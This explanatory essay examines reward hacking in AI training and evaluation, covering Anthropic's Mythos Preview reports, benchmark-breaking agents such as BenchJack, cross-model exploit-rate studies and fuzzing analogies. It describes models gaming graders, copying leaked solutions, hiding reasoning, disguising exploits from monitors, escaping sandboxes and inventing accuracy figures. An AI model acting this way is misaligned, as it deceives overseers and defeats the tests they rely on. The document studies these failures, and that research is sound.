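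Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the developers looked for such behaviour. They sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training run. Tools based on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised each transcript and rated how surprising or concerning it was. Researchers then read some of the summaries and transcripts.

In the most notable exploit, the policy got around its environment's network restrictions and downloaded data that let it skip the assigned work. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes (complete attempts at a task) and succeeded in about 0.01% of all episodes.

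When something blocked its way, the policy sometimes gave itself more access. For example, it reached a command line from a point-and-click interface, or recovered information deliberately hidden from it. The summarising tool flagged this behaviour in about 0.2% of episodes, and instructions not to do it didn't always prevent it.

A success rate of 0.01% is low, but at 10,000 responses per step it means about one success per step. The rate is also an average over many environments and much of the run, so it can't show whether use of the exploit was growing. A steady rate of 0.01% throughout would give the same average as no successes until the last tenth of the run and a rate of 0.1% from then on.

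A review of this kind can miss rarer exploits. If developers sample 300,000 episodes from a run of 30 million, an exploit that occurs once in a million episodes has a 74% chance of not appearing in the sample, even though the policy will have used it about 30 times during the run.

Some of the reward hacking in this run was of a kind Anthropic had seen in earlier runs. Anthropic also reports two exploits it hadn't seen before, both in evaluations rather than in training. In one evaluation, Mythos Preview had to speed up the training of a language model, and a timer measured how long a particular function call took. Mythos Preview moved the computation into another function that ran outside the timed call, so the timed call only had to look up the result. In the other evaluation, a forecasting task, it found the test data that the grader used and trained its forecasting program on that data.

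Anthropic hadn't seen either exploit when earlier Claude models took these evaluations. Both flaws were presumably there at the time, so this is better evidence than anything in the training reports that a stronger model finds more flaws. But the earlier models may have had few attempts, and they may also have noticed the flaws and chosen not to exploit them.

Training runs are harder to compare because developers repair some environments, drop others and add new ones between models. If a new model exploits a flaw that Anthropic has never seen, the previous model may have missed it or may never have trained in that environment.

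### What the monitors miss

Developers learn about most of these exploits from automated monitors, so the reported rates depend on what the monitors can detect. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on a set of realistic exploits, and it flagged about 90% of them often enough that staff would have treated them as a severe issue.

Some of the exploits the monitor missed look much like ordinary work. It didn't reliably flag policies that completed only the graded part of a task. In the map task, for example, a policy might exploit the grader's use of only small maps by writing a function that handles small maps correctly but fails on large ones. The monitor also missed a policy that stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. In another case, the monitor mistook an attempted exploit for inefficient tool use.

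Another exploit went undetected because the prompt had described it as acceptable. Anthropic sometimes uses such prompts deliberately, a technique called inoculation prompting. The aim is for a model that uses the exploit to learn that it is following instructions, not that cheating is generally acceptable.

The 90% applies only to exploits that Anthropic already knew about or could construct, and the rate for unknown flaws could be much lower.

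Anthropic also tested whether a policy could disguise an exploit from the monitor. It asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts that the monitor reliably caught so that they would be harder to detect. A single rewrite reduced detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every exploit still counted as severe. In a harder test of the monitor, Mythos Preview could make up to 50 edits over ten rounds and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of the exploits then fell below the severity threshold.

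Anthropic considers the harder test unrealistic because it doesn't train its models against this monitor, so a policy gets no feedback on what the monitor flags. A policy could still learn some of the same disguises if the grader penalizes the signs the monitor looks for.

Policies can also leave relevant thoughts out of their written reasoning. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found a small number of training episodes in which the model considered how the grader would score its work but didn't write this down. In one, it considered how to disguise certain actions so that the grader wouldn't notice them.

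An error in the environments may have encouraged this. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, the code that calculated the reward had access to the model's reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its reasoning. The company doesn't know how much the error affected the model. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a fault in the environments can persist through the training of several models.

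### Solutions left lying around

Two research groups published details of their own training environments in 2026. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter models to fix bugs, add features to software, use a command line and do office work. These models are smaller than the leading commercial ones but learn from similar kinds of tasks.

In a set of tasks called CodeWorld, a policy had to write a missing feature of a real software project. Working code for it sometimes remained elsewhere in the environment, such as in a folder of compiled files, a compressed package or a cache of installed software. The policy could copy that code into place and pass the tests. In other tasks, it could look up the bug fix in the project's Git history, the record of changes to the code.

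In one early training run, policies used leaked solutions in 12.33% of all attempts at CodeWorld tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. Therefore, at most about 29% of attempts earned a reward, and at most about 16% earned one without a leaked solution.

CodeWorld tasks are also difficult, which makes exploits more likely. Zhang and colleagues screened 3,122 of them with another model, which failed all eight attempts on 2,566.

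A policy can find these exploits by searching the files for something useful, without deep insight into the grader. A policy that knows how programmers usually organise a project is much more likely to look in the right folder than one choosing at random. The developers had left the solutions there by mistake, and discovered this because policies used them.

Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified, including the Git history that exposed fixes, and protected the test files from changes. These repairs cover only leaks that someone has noticed. Rogero describes a repair that didn't hold. The team behind Qwen3-Coder-Next, a Chinese programming model, blocked certain actions involving the code-sharing site GitHub, but the model's agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

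In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model across 147 environments and audited the environments for exploits. Their categories include leaked reference answers, solutions that a policy can recover from the environment, lookup tables, and constant answers that earn a minimum reward. In the map task, a lookup table could be a function that stores the twenty right answers. If the grader gave partial credit, a function that always returned the most common distance would earn a small reward without reading the map.

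In Zarov and colleagues' system, up to nine agents work as an organisation, sharing files and a message board. With nine agents, if each has a small chance p of finding a leaked solution, the chance that at least one finds it is about 9p, and that agent can tell the others. The training algorithm then gives every agent the same advantage based on the group's result. An exploit may therefore become common sooner than it would if each agent worked alone, although the experiments weren't designed to test this.

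### A grader that needed three repairs

Zhang and colleagues also describe in unusual detail how a repair can fail. Their office tasks were graded partly by a language model, which was too lenient about invalid commands. At training step 93, one attempt received the full reward of 1 although the software had rejected 90 commands over its 144 turns. Two steps later, all 256 attempts in the batch contained rejected commands, which affected 94.3% of turns. Rewards then collapsed because the policy could no longer use its tools properly.

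The policy may not have been exploiting the judge in any deliberate sense. It had picked up a bad habit that the judge failed to punish, and training had reinforced the habit along with whatever useful work those attempts contained. Zhang and colleagues returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the rules, and had to do so twice more:

| Training broke down at step | Restarted from step | Change |
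|---|---|---|
| 97 | 70 | Deducted 0.1 from the reward for each badly formed command, down to a minimum of zero |
| 146 | 130 | Cut the limit on turns from 150 to 50 and halved the limit on the length of responses |
| 187 | 170 | Ended the attempt with zero reward at the first badly formed command |

Training then stayed stable until at least step 270. The first penalty had a gap, because further errors could not lower an attempt's reward once it had reached zero. Only the last rule made it impossible to earn any reward after a badly formed command.

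The three restarts lost only 60 training steps in total because the fault caused an obvious collapse. An exploit that raises the reward causes no such collapse, and developers may mistake its effect for progress.

### Whether repair keeps pace

Anthropic has been building tools to monitor what its models learn in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7. These tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. A person had to decide what to do with each flagged environment, and exploits and misconfigurations were appearing faster than staff could fix or remove them.

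In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software behind them, set a common specification for environments and rewards, and asked the people who had built the environments to test and repair them. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before anyone could use it for training again.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix, some for broken tasks or configuration errors rather than exploits. Finding and repairing the problems took a month of concentrated effort. Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview, which it announced in early April, before this overhaul.

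Some flawed environments still escape detection despite the overhaul. After security incidents in July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks to add real-time monitoring. In a later assessment of those incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward bad behaviour.

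This assessment also describes a search that missed an incident. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access to real computer systems and reported three incidents. It then discovered that the search had left out a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments, found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That result is reassuring about serious break-ins, but the scan began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed an exploit like the early exit.

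Rogero recounts that for more than two months in 2026, OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for managing software. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It withdrew the models' access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. Shortly afterwards, they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests.

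The messages may not have earned any reward directly, so this isn't a simple case of reward hacking. But the models had already learned to look for ways around restrictions, and the first fix lasted only days.

### Training only on known flaws

Anthropic has also tested what could happen without these repairs. It trained a model of its large Opus class, called Hacker-Opus, on 80 real environments with known exploits. For each environment, either monitoring had caught a policy exploiting it during a real training run, or reviewers had found that a policy could exploit it.

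Hacker-Opus developed a strong tendency to pursue high scores, even by causing harm. Anthropic found that Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems in simulations where another language model simulated the computer systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function. The model it had started from and several of Anthropic's released models didn't behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

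A policy like this could expose hard-to-find flaws in many environments, because a model driven to raise its score has a reason to look for flaws in all of them. The drive would probably be weaker after an ordinary training run than in the experiment, because Hacker-Opus trained on environments that Anthropic had chosen for their flaws. An ordinary run also includes many sound environments, which reward honest work.

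The experiment also doesn't show how many exploits a stronger model would be the first to find. Some of the environments that reviewers identified may have had flaws that no policy had ever exploited, and the most useful figure would be how many of those flaws Hacker-Opus discovered. Anthropic's summary gives only the total of 80 and a description of the model's overall behaviour.

### Estimating what nobody has found

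These reports cover only flaws that someone noticed and chose to publish. Anthropic appears often partly because it discloses a lot, so its frequent appearance doesn't mean that its environments are worse than those of developers who disclose less. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. His verdict is fairly positive, assuming that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst. The public version of the Mythos Preview update also omits passages, some of them to protect intellectual property.

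Developers could estimate how many flawed environments remain undiscovered with a method that biologists use to count animals. They would need two separate searches of the same environments, such as a review before training and monitoring during it. Suppose monitoring finds exploits in 50 environments and the review finds them in 45, with 15 environments found by both. The review has caught 15 of the 50 that monitoring found, or 30%. If it also catches 30% of all the flawed environments, there must be 45/0.3 = 150 of them. The two searches together have found 80, which leaves 70 undiscovered.

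This calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, which is unlikely if both rely on similar language models. Such searches would tend to catch the same obvious flaws and miss the same obscure ones, which would inflate the overlap and make the estimate of 70 too low.

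## Whether stronger models exploit flawed tasks more often

If a flawed task is safe only because models haven't found the flaw, stronger models should exploit it more often than weaker ones. Studies that compare many models on flawed tasks have conflicting results. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. In ImpossibleBench, a 2025 test, more capable models also generally cheated more, but the exception was Anthropic's Claude models. Rogero, who reviews both, also cites a study that found less reward hacking in more capable models.

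### Rates that seem to clash

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that tested the features together. For a database, one visible test might join two tables, another might group the results, and a hidden test might do both. The researchers measured reward hacking as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, and the gap was smaller for stronger models.

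Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared 13 models on data processing and programming tasks with several steps. The tasks offered shortcuts such as skipping a required check or altering the code that measures speed. Half of the models appear here:

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
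| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but on the standard tasks Opus never used an exploit, while o3 used one in 11.8% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed slightly more tasks than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and exploited fewer. A model's ability at the tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how often it exploits them.

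DeepSeek trained V3 and R1-Zero from the same pretrained model, V3 mainly to imitate good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero used exploits far more often than V3 in all four task families. This suggests that reinforcement learning makes exploits more likely, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and their training also differed in other ways.

The range is wider in the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Fakti.bg reports that reward hacking rates across 25 scenarios were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. Some of the strongest public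 models had some of the lowest rates.

Strong models look much worse in other tests. Rogero cites an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on the same set of software tasks. METR also found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

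### Ability and willingness

Like exploit propensity, all these rates combine finding an exploit with using it. Let f be the probability that a model finds an exploit during an attempt, and u the probability that it uses an exploit it has found. The exploit rate is then

r = f × u.

Suppose an old model finds an exploit in 20% of attempts and uses it in half of those, so its exploitation rate is 10%. Its successor finds the exploit in 80% of attempts but uses it in only 5% of those, so its rate is 4%. The exploitation rate has fallen by more than half, although the new model is four times as likely to find the exploit.

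Since u can't exceed 1, f must be at least as large as r. Gemini 3.8 Flash must therefore have found exploits in at least 62.8% of its attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra could have found them in anywhere from 0.8% to 100% of its attempts, so a low r is not evidence that a model can't find exploits.

Whether a model can solve the task honestly also affects u, because a model that can has less reason to cheat. Suppose two models each find an exploit in half of their attempts. Both use it 2% of the time if they can solve the task honestly and 40% of the time if they can't. The weaker model can solve 30% of the tasks and the stronger one 90%. The weaker model's exploit rate is about 14% and the stronger one's is about 3%, even though they are equally good at finding exploits and equally likely to use them when they can't solve the task. If the stronger model is then given harder tasks and can solve only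 30% of them, its exploit rate also rises to about 14%.

Thaman found this kind of rise on harder tasks, which had up to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks, but the same available exploits. All 13 models used exploits more often on the harder tasks. The increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be statistically significant individually, but an increase in all 13 models is unlikely to be due to chance.

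Another possible cause, besides being stuck, is that models had more opportunity to come across an exploit on the harder tasks. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls on those tasks and 12 on the standard ones. In one task, a model had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which took about eight tool calls when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the files in the task folder, noticed an index that contained the answers, and copied them in two calls. A model that spends longer looking through files is more likely to see such an index, even if it is no more willing to use it.

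Developers usually train stronger models on harder tasks, so an exploit rate measured on last year's tasks may be too low for this year's training. ImpossibleBench uses the extreme case, tests that no honest solution can pass, so any model that passes must have used an exploit. Its rates therefore don't depend on how well a model can solve tasks honestly, but they still combine how often the model finds an exploit with how often it uses one it has found.

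### What a smaller gap measures

SpecBench's gap between visible and hidden test scores depends mostly on programming ability. Zhao and colleagues examined the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built the features separately without making them work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its code for grouping results couldn't use columns from a joined table. Stronger models are better at building complete systems, so their gap would shrink even if they were also better at finding exploits.

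The largest gaps did include some deliberate exploits. One agent had to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up those results, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software chose the table because its visible score was higher. Across the experiment, extra search steps didn't reliably shrink the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew.

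The difference between a deliberate exploit and an incomplete program matters less for training. If the visible tests were the grader, they would reward the disconnected database as much as a sound one. A smaller gap in stronger models is therefore good news about such graders, since stronger models more often do the work that the tests don't check. But it doesn't show that the answer table has become harder to find.

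### How willingness changes

Models have sometimes used exploits while apparently knowing that nobody wanted them to. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked about them. Rogero reproduces METR's results for different prompts. The rate of exploitation was 80% with the original prompt, 80% when METR added a request not to cheat, and 95% when METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended.

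Models don't always treat an exploit as cheating. Where Thaman could see a model's reasoning, 72% of exploit runs contained an explicit justification, often about saving time. In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a prediction program. It read the script that checked submissions and found that it never loaded the program. The model then submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures, reasoning that it should prioritise a valid submission given the time available.

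Developers can lower u without making exploits harder to find. OpenAI's latest models may be an example. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as Sol, another of its models. According to *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, the model also meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that it could do serious damage to well-defended targets in new ways. A model this good at attacking software can probably find flaws in a test script, so failure to find them is unlikely to explain a low exploit rate.

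Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, may also partly explain the low rates. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will have a lower u in evaluations than elsewhere. OpenAI says that this awareness limits what its results show.

An exploit rate that looks excellent in an evaluation could still be high enough for reinforcement learning to amplify. In Lyu and colleagues' junk-answer experiment, policies on hard problems usually adopted an exploit if it initially earned reward in at least 0.75% of answers. That is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% in Gray Swan's tracker. The two settings are very different, though, and a released model has usually had safety training that a policy still in training may lack.

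This makes restraint a weaker protection than the difficulty of finding flaws. If training rewards the few exploits a policy uses, u can rise even if the policy gets no better at finding them. Anthropic's Hacker-Opus, which was trained only on environments with known flaws, shows how far such training can change a model's behaviour.

### Asking models to look for exploits

To measure ability more directly, researchers can tell a model to look for exploits, which should bring u close to 1 if the model cooperates. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were equally good at finding exploits when asked to look for them, but GPT-OSS used exploits far more often without being asked.

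Based on the unprompted rate divided by the prompted rate, GPT-OSS used about 70% of the exploits it could find and Qwen used fewer than 15%. From the unprompted rates alone, GPT-OSS would have seemed at least five times as good at finding exploits. These estimates are rough because asking a model to look for exploits also makes it search harder, so some of Qwen's apparent restraint may just be a lack of searching.

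The models in these experiments varied in their ability to find exploits. The smaller Qwen 3 4B failed to find many types, and Meta's Llama models were significantly worse at finding exploits on request. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find. The exception was replacing part of a program with a mock version, which the two larger models managed only after fine-tuning.

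The difference is larger in attacks on ordinary software. The ExploitGym test gives models a known bug to turn into a working attack. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 127 times with two hours per attempt and 204 times with six hours, with no clear sign of levelling off. Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off near 15 successes within the first half hour. Both models were told to attack, so most of this difference probably comes from ability.

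The extra time helped only the stronger model, which suggests that a longer training run may also uncover more when the policy is stronger. ExploitGym supplies the bug, so it mainly tests whether a model can use a flaw, not whether it can find one. Some agents, however, decided the bug they were given was useless and searched the source code for others. The rebuilt map task relies on the same kind of software to keep a submitted function away from the grader.

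### An agent that breaks benchmarks

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent solely to find exploits in benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, describes its results on eight of them. The agent solved no tasks, yet it scored 100% on five benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants), and 73% on OSWorld (a test of using a desktop computer).

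*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, BenchJack, which runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. BenchJack first reads the benchmark's code and maps every point where the grader handles something the model under test can change. It then checks for eight types of flaw, such as answers the model can access or a grader that runs submitted code. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's normal procedure and keeps improving it.

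BenchJack reached nearly perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks and listed 219 separate flaws. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. A nine-line settings file was enough to pass almost all of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real software bugs. The file makes the testing software report every test as a pass, as did one of the three exploits that Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed in training.

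BenchJack can read the grader's code, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes an adversary can, but the finished exploit may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. The near-perfect scores therefore show that these benchmarks were never hard to exploit in the cryptographic sense.

A model that takes such a benchmark normally uses exploits much less often, because it doesn't search for them, doesn't find them or declines to use them. The programming model IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project's history. In a review by Cursor that Rogero cites, another model judged that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful attempts at the related SWE-bench Pro. How visible the scoring is to the model also matters. Buntz writes that in METR's 2025 tests, reward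 hacking reached 100% on certain tasks where the models could see the scoring function.

The Berkeley researchers also had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack searched again, the number of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the repaired benchmarks. For example, BenchJack could usually get around the repair on benchmarks where the model and the grader share a computer process.

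The researchers ran three rounds of repair and search on four better-designed benchmarks. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites. Wang and colleagues call those two unhackable, but a stronger agent might still find exploits where this one found no more. They used only Claude Code for these audits, so the results don't show how the number of exploits found varies between models.

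### Planted answers in simple games

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied how hard an exploit was to find. They had models play text games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a secret five-letter word, with access to a simulated file system. They hid exploits there, such as buggy game code or a file containing the answer, and software recorded whenever a model used one.

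In one Wordle experiment, researchers hid a file containing the answer at six levels of difficulty and ran each model 30 times per level. At the easiest level, the prompt included the file's location, and both Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file every time. At the next level, the file was in the model's starting folder among other files, so the model only had to list the folder's contents to find it. Neither model opened the file at this level or any harder one.

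Both models were therefore willing to read the answer but didn't find it. They may also have taken the prompt's mention of the file as permission to open it, and may not have thought to look without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro still found the file at some harder levels, but less often as difficulty increased. The hardest level encrypted the answer and put the key in another folder.

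Seeing no exploits in 30 runs is weak evidence of safety, because the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. At that rate, a training run with 10,000 responses per step would produce about 1,000 exploits per step.

Models also found more exploits when they could see their earlier games. The researchers had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with all earlier games kept in context. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they first used the hidden answer, then almost always used it again in later games. Testing only the first game would have underestimated how often these models cheat. No training took place between games, so a model can start using an exploit repeatedly within a single long attempt, before reinforcement learning adjusts any weights.

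Gemini 3.1 Pro also showed that a model can find a flaw without exploiting it. In one game, it discovered a bug that filled in missing letters from the secret word whenever a guess was too short. It decided that exploiting the bug would break the rules and went back to guessing, but it also started looking for where the game stored the secret word. A count of how often models used the bug would not show that Gemini had found it.

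In a larger comparison of 12 models on 21 games, the rates depended heavily on the type of exploit:

| Model | Read a hidden answer | Used a bug in the game | Read the opponent's instructions | Average over four types | Games won without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 9.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 9.5% | 58.3% |
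| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 20.2% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 28.5% | 50.7% |

The fourth type was inserting text into what the opponent saw, which few models did. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the average exploit rate and the share of games won without cheating is only about 0.3. It nearly disappears without Gemma 4, which won the fewest games. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 would rank as the safest models in a test with only hidden answers, although both often exploited bugs.

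The definition of an exploit also affects these rates. Roth and colleagues count any reading of the hidden answer as an exploit, but the prompt gives the model access to the files and doesn't forbid opening them, so a model may read the answer while just exploring them. When they told models not to use hacks or unintended behaviour, exploit rates fell for all five models they tested but didn't reach zero.

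### The comparison nobody has made

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) do not infer a general effect of scale from differences in reward hacking between models, because those differences also depend on training, prompts, architecture and the choice of tasks. They ask researchers to report what they count as one case, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs they made, how they decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

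To separate the effect of ability, researchers would need to give one frozen set of flawed environments to successive models from the same developer, with the same tools and number of attempts. They would also have to repeat the test under different instructions:

| What the model receives | What its exploit rate measures |
|---|---|
| The ordinary task | Finding and use together |
| The task and a request to look for exploits | Mostly the ability to find exploits |
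| The task and a full description of the exploit, with no request to use it | Mostly the willingness to use it |
| The task, the description and a request to use it | The ability to carry it out |

If stronger models found more exploits when asked to look for them, this would be direct evidence that obscurity offers less protection as models improve. If only their rate of exploiting flaws on the ordinary task changed, the likelier explanation would be a change in willingness. Existing studies cover parts of this comparison. Thaman compared many models but only on ordinary tasks, EleutherAI added a request to look for exploits but compared few models, and Roth and colleagues revealed an exploit's location in only one game.

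If researchers include only known flaws, they leave out the most obscure ones. They could instead freeze environments in which an earlier model never used an exploit, then count how many new exploits each later model finds. They would have to keep the environments private, because a later model's pretraining data might otherwise describe the flaws.

Very rare exploits would still be expensive to study. To have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 attempts, researchers need about 300,000 attempts. Thaman reports costs of $5 to $50 per attempt for leading models, so testing one model in one environment could cost between $1.5 million and $15 million. Developers are in a better position to study these exploits because a large training run already produces millions of attempts.

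## What long-hidden software flaws show about obscurity

Training environments are too new to show how long a flaw can stay hidden, but ordinary software has a record going back decades. Operating systems, web servers and encryption libraries contain old mistakes, and many people have had good reasons to look for them. When a flaw in such a program goes unnoticed for 20 years, it may be because nobody looked in the right place or had a good enough method, rather than because the flaw was hard to find.

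### What random testing can find

Fuzzing is a common way to look for flaws. A tool feeds a program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing requires no understanding of the program, so it finds flaws much as a policy comes across an exploit by chance.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of discoveries grows with computing power. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They estimated what extra machines would achieve by rescaling the recorded times, assuming that six machines would find in one hour what one machine found in six hours.

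With 512 machines, a fuzzer would need less than a minute to find the same bugs that one machine found in about six hours. But finding each additional bug requires multiplying the number of machines rather than adding a few.

This happens because some bugs are far rarer than others. If pᵢ is the chance that a single input triggers bug i, the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n].

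Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers a program's most common bug, one in 2,000 triggers the next, one in 4,000 the one after that, and so on. Each time the number of inputs doubles, the fuzzer finds about one more bug. Going from 1,000 inputs to a million takes about ten doublings and finds about ten more bugs. Finding the next ten takes a billion inputs.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines. It then runs its fuzzer on 2.5 million machines for a month, and finds and fixes five more bugs. By their law, an attacker using the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five others.

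This supports leaving rare exploits unfixed if the policy searches as blindly as a fuzzer. A training run twice as long would find only a few exploits that the shorter run missed. But doubling the number of answers still roughly doubles the chance of finding any particular rare exploit.

The law also applies only to a fixed fuzzer. Böhme and Falk quote security researcher Cornelius Aschermann, who points out that better methods can reduce the effort needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. In the example above, a method that made every bug 1,000 times as likely to turn up would find about ten more bugs with the same number of inputs. Reading the code could help far more with some bugs than with others, so a bug that a fuzzer would very rarely find might be easy for a good reader to spot.

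### Whether finding flaws uses them up

If developers fix each flaw that someone finds, the supply should eventually run down. Security researchers have disagreed about whether it does.

In the 2004 workshop paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used a public database to count the flaws reported in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 as each version aged. None of the four showed a reliable decline in reported flaws. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they first appeared, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Even an analysis that exaggerated the decline gave a half-life of about three years.

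Rescorla therefore doubted that finding and publishing flaws was worthwhile. If a program has so many that nobody is likely to find the same one again, publishing one mainly tells attackers about it. The case for leaving unfound exploits in training environments also assumes that nobody will find them.

*Milk or Wine*, a 2006 paper by Ozment and Schechter, reported a different result. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security, and searched its old source code to find when each flaw first appeared. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws, of which 87 were already in the code when that period began. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of all the flaws present at the start, which would leave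 about 42.

But the decline was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the older flaws, in a system where 61% of the code stayed the same throughout the study. Developers of training environments change their collections much faster, so they may add new flaws before they find most of the old ones.

Neither study could measure how hard people were searching or how skilled they were. A fall in reports could therefore mean that fewer flaws remained or that fewer people were looking. The 67.6% estimate also depends on the methods people had at the time, and provides little information about flaws those methods couldn't find.

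Later data suggest that people often find the same flaws. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and estimated that more than one party had independently found 12.7% of them. The figure for Android was 21.9%. Some flaws are probably much easier to find than others, and the harder ones can stay hidden for a very long time. If programs instead contained a nearly endless supply of equally obscure flaws, two people would almost never find the same one.

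### What changed when AI models searched

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes about a month of searching for unknown flaws with Anthropic's model. The researchers gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model could read the code, run the program and test its ideas. Each copy of the model focused on a different file, and the researchers started with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain flaws.

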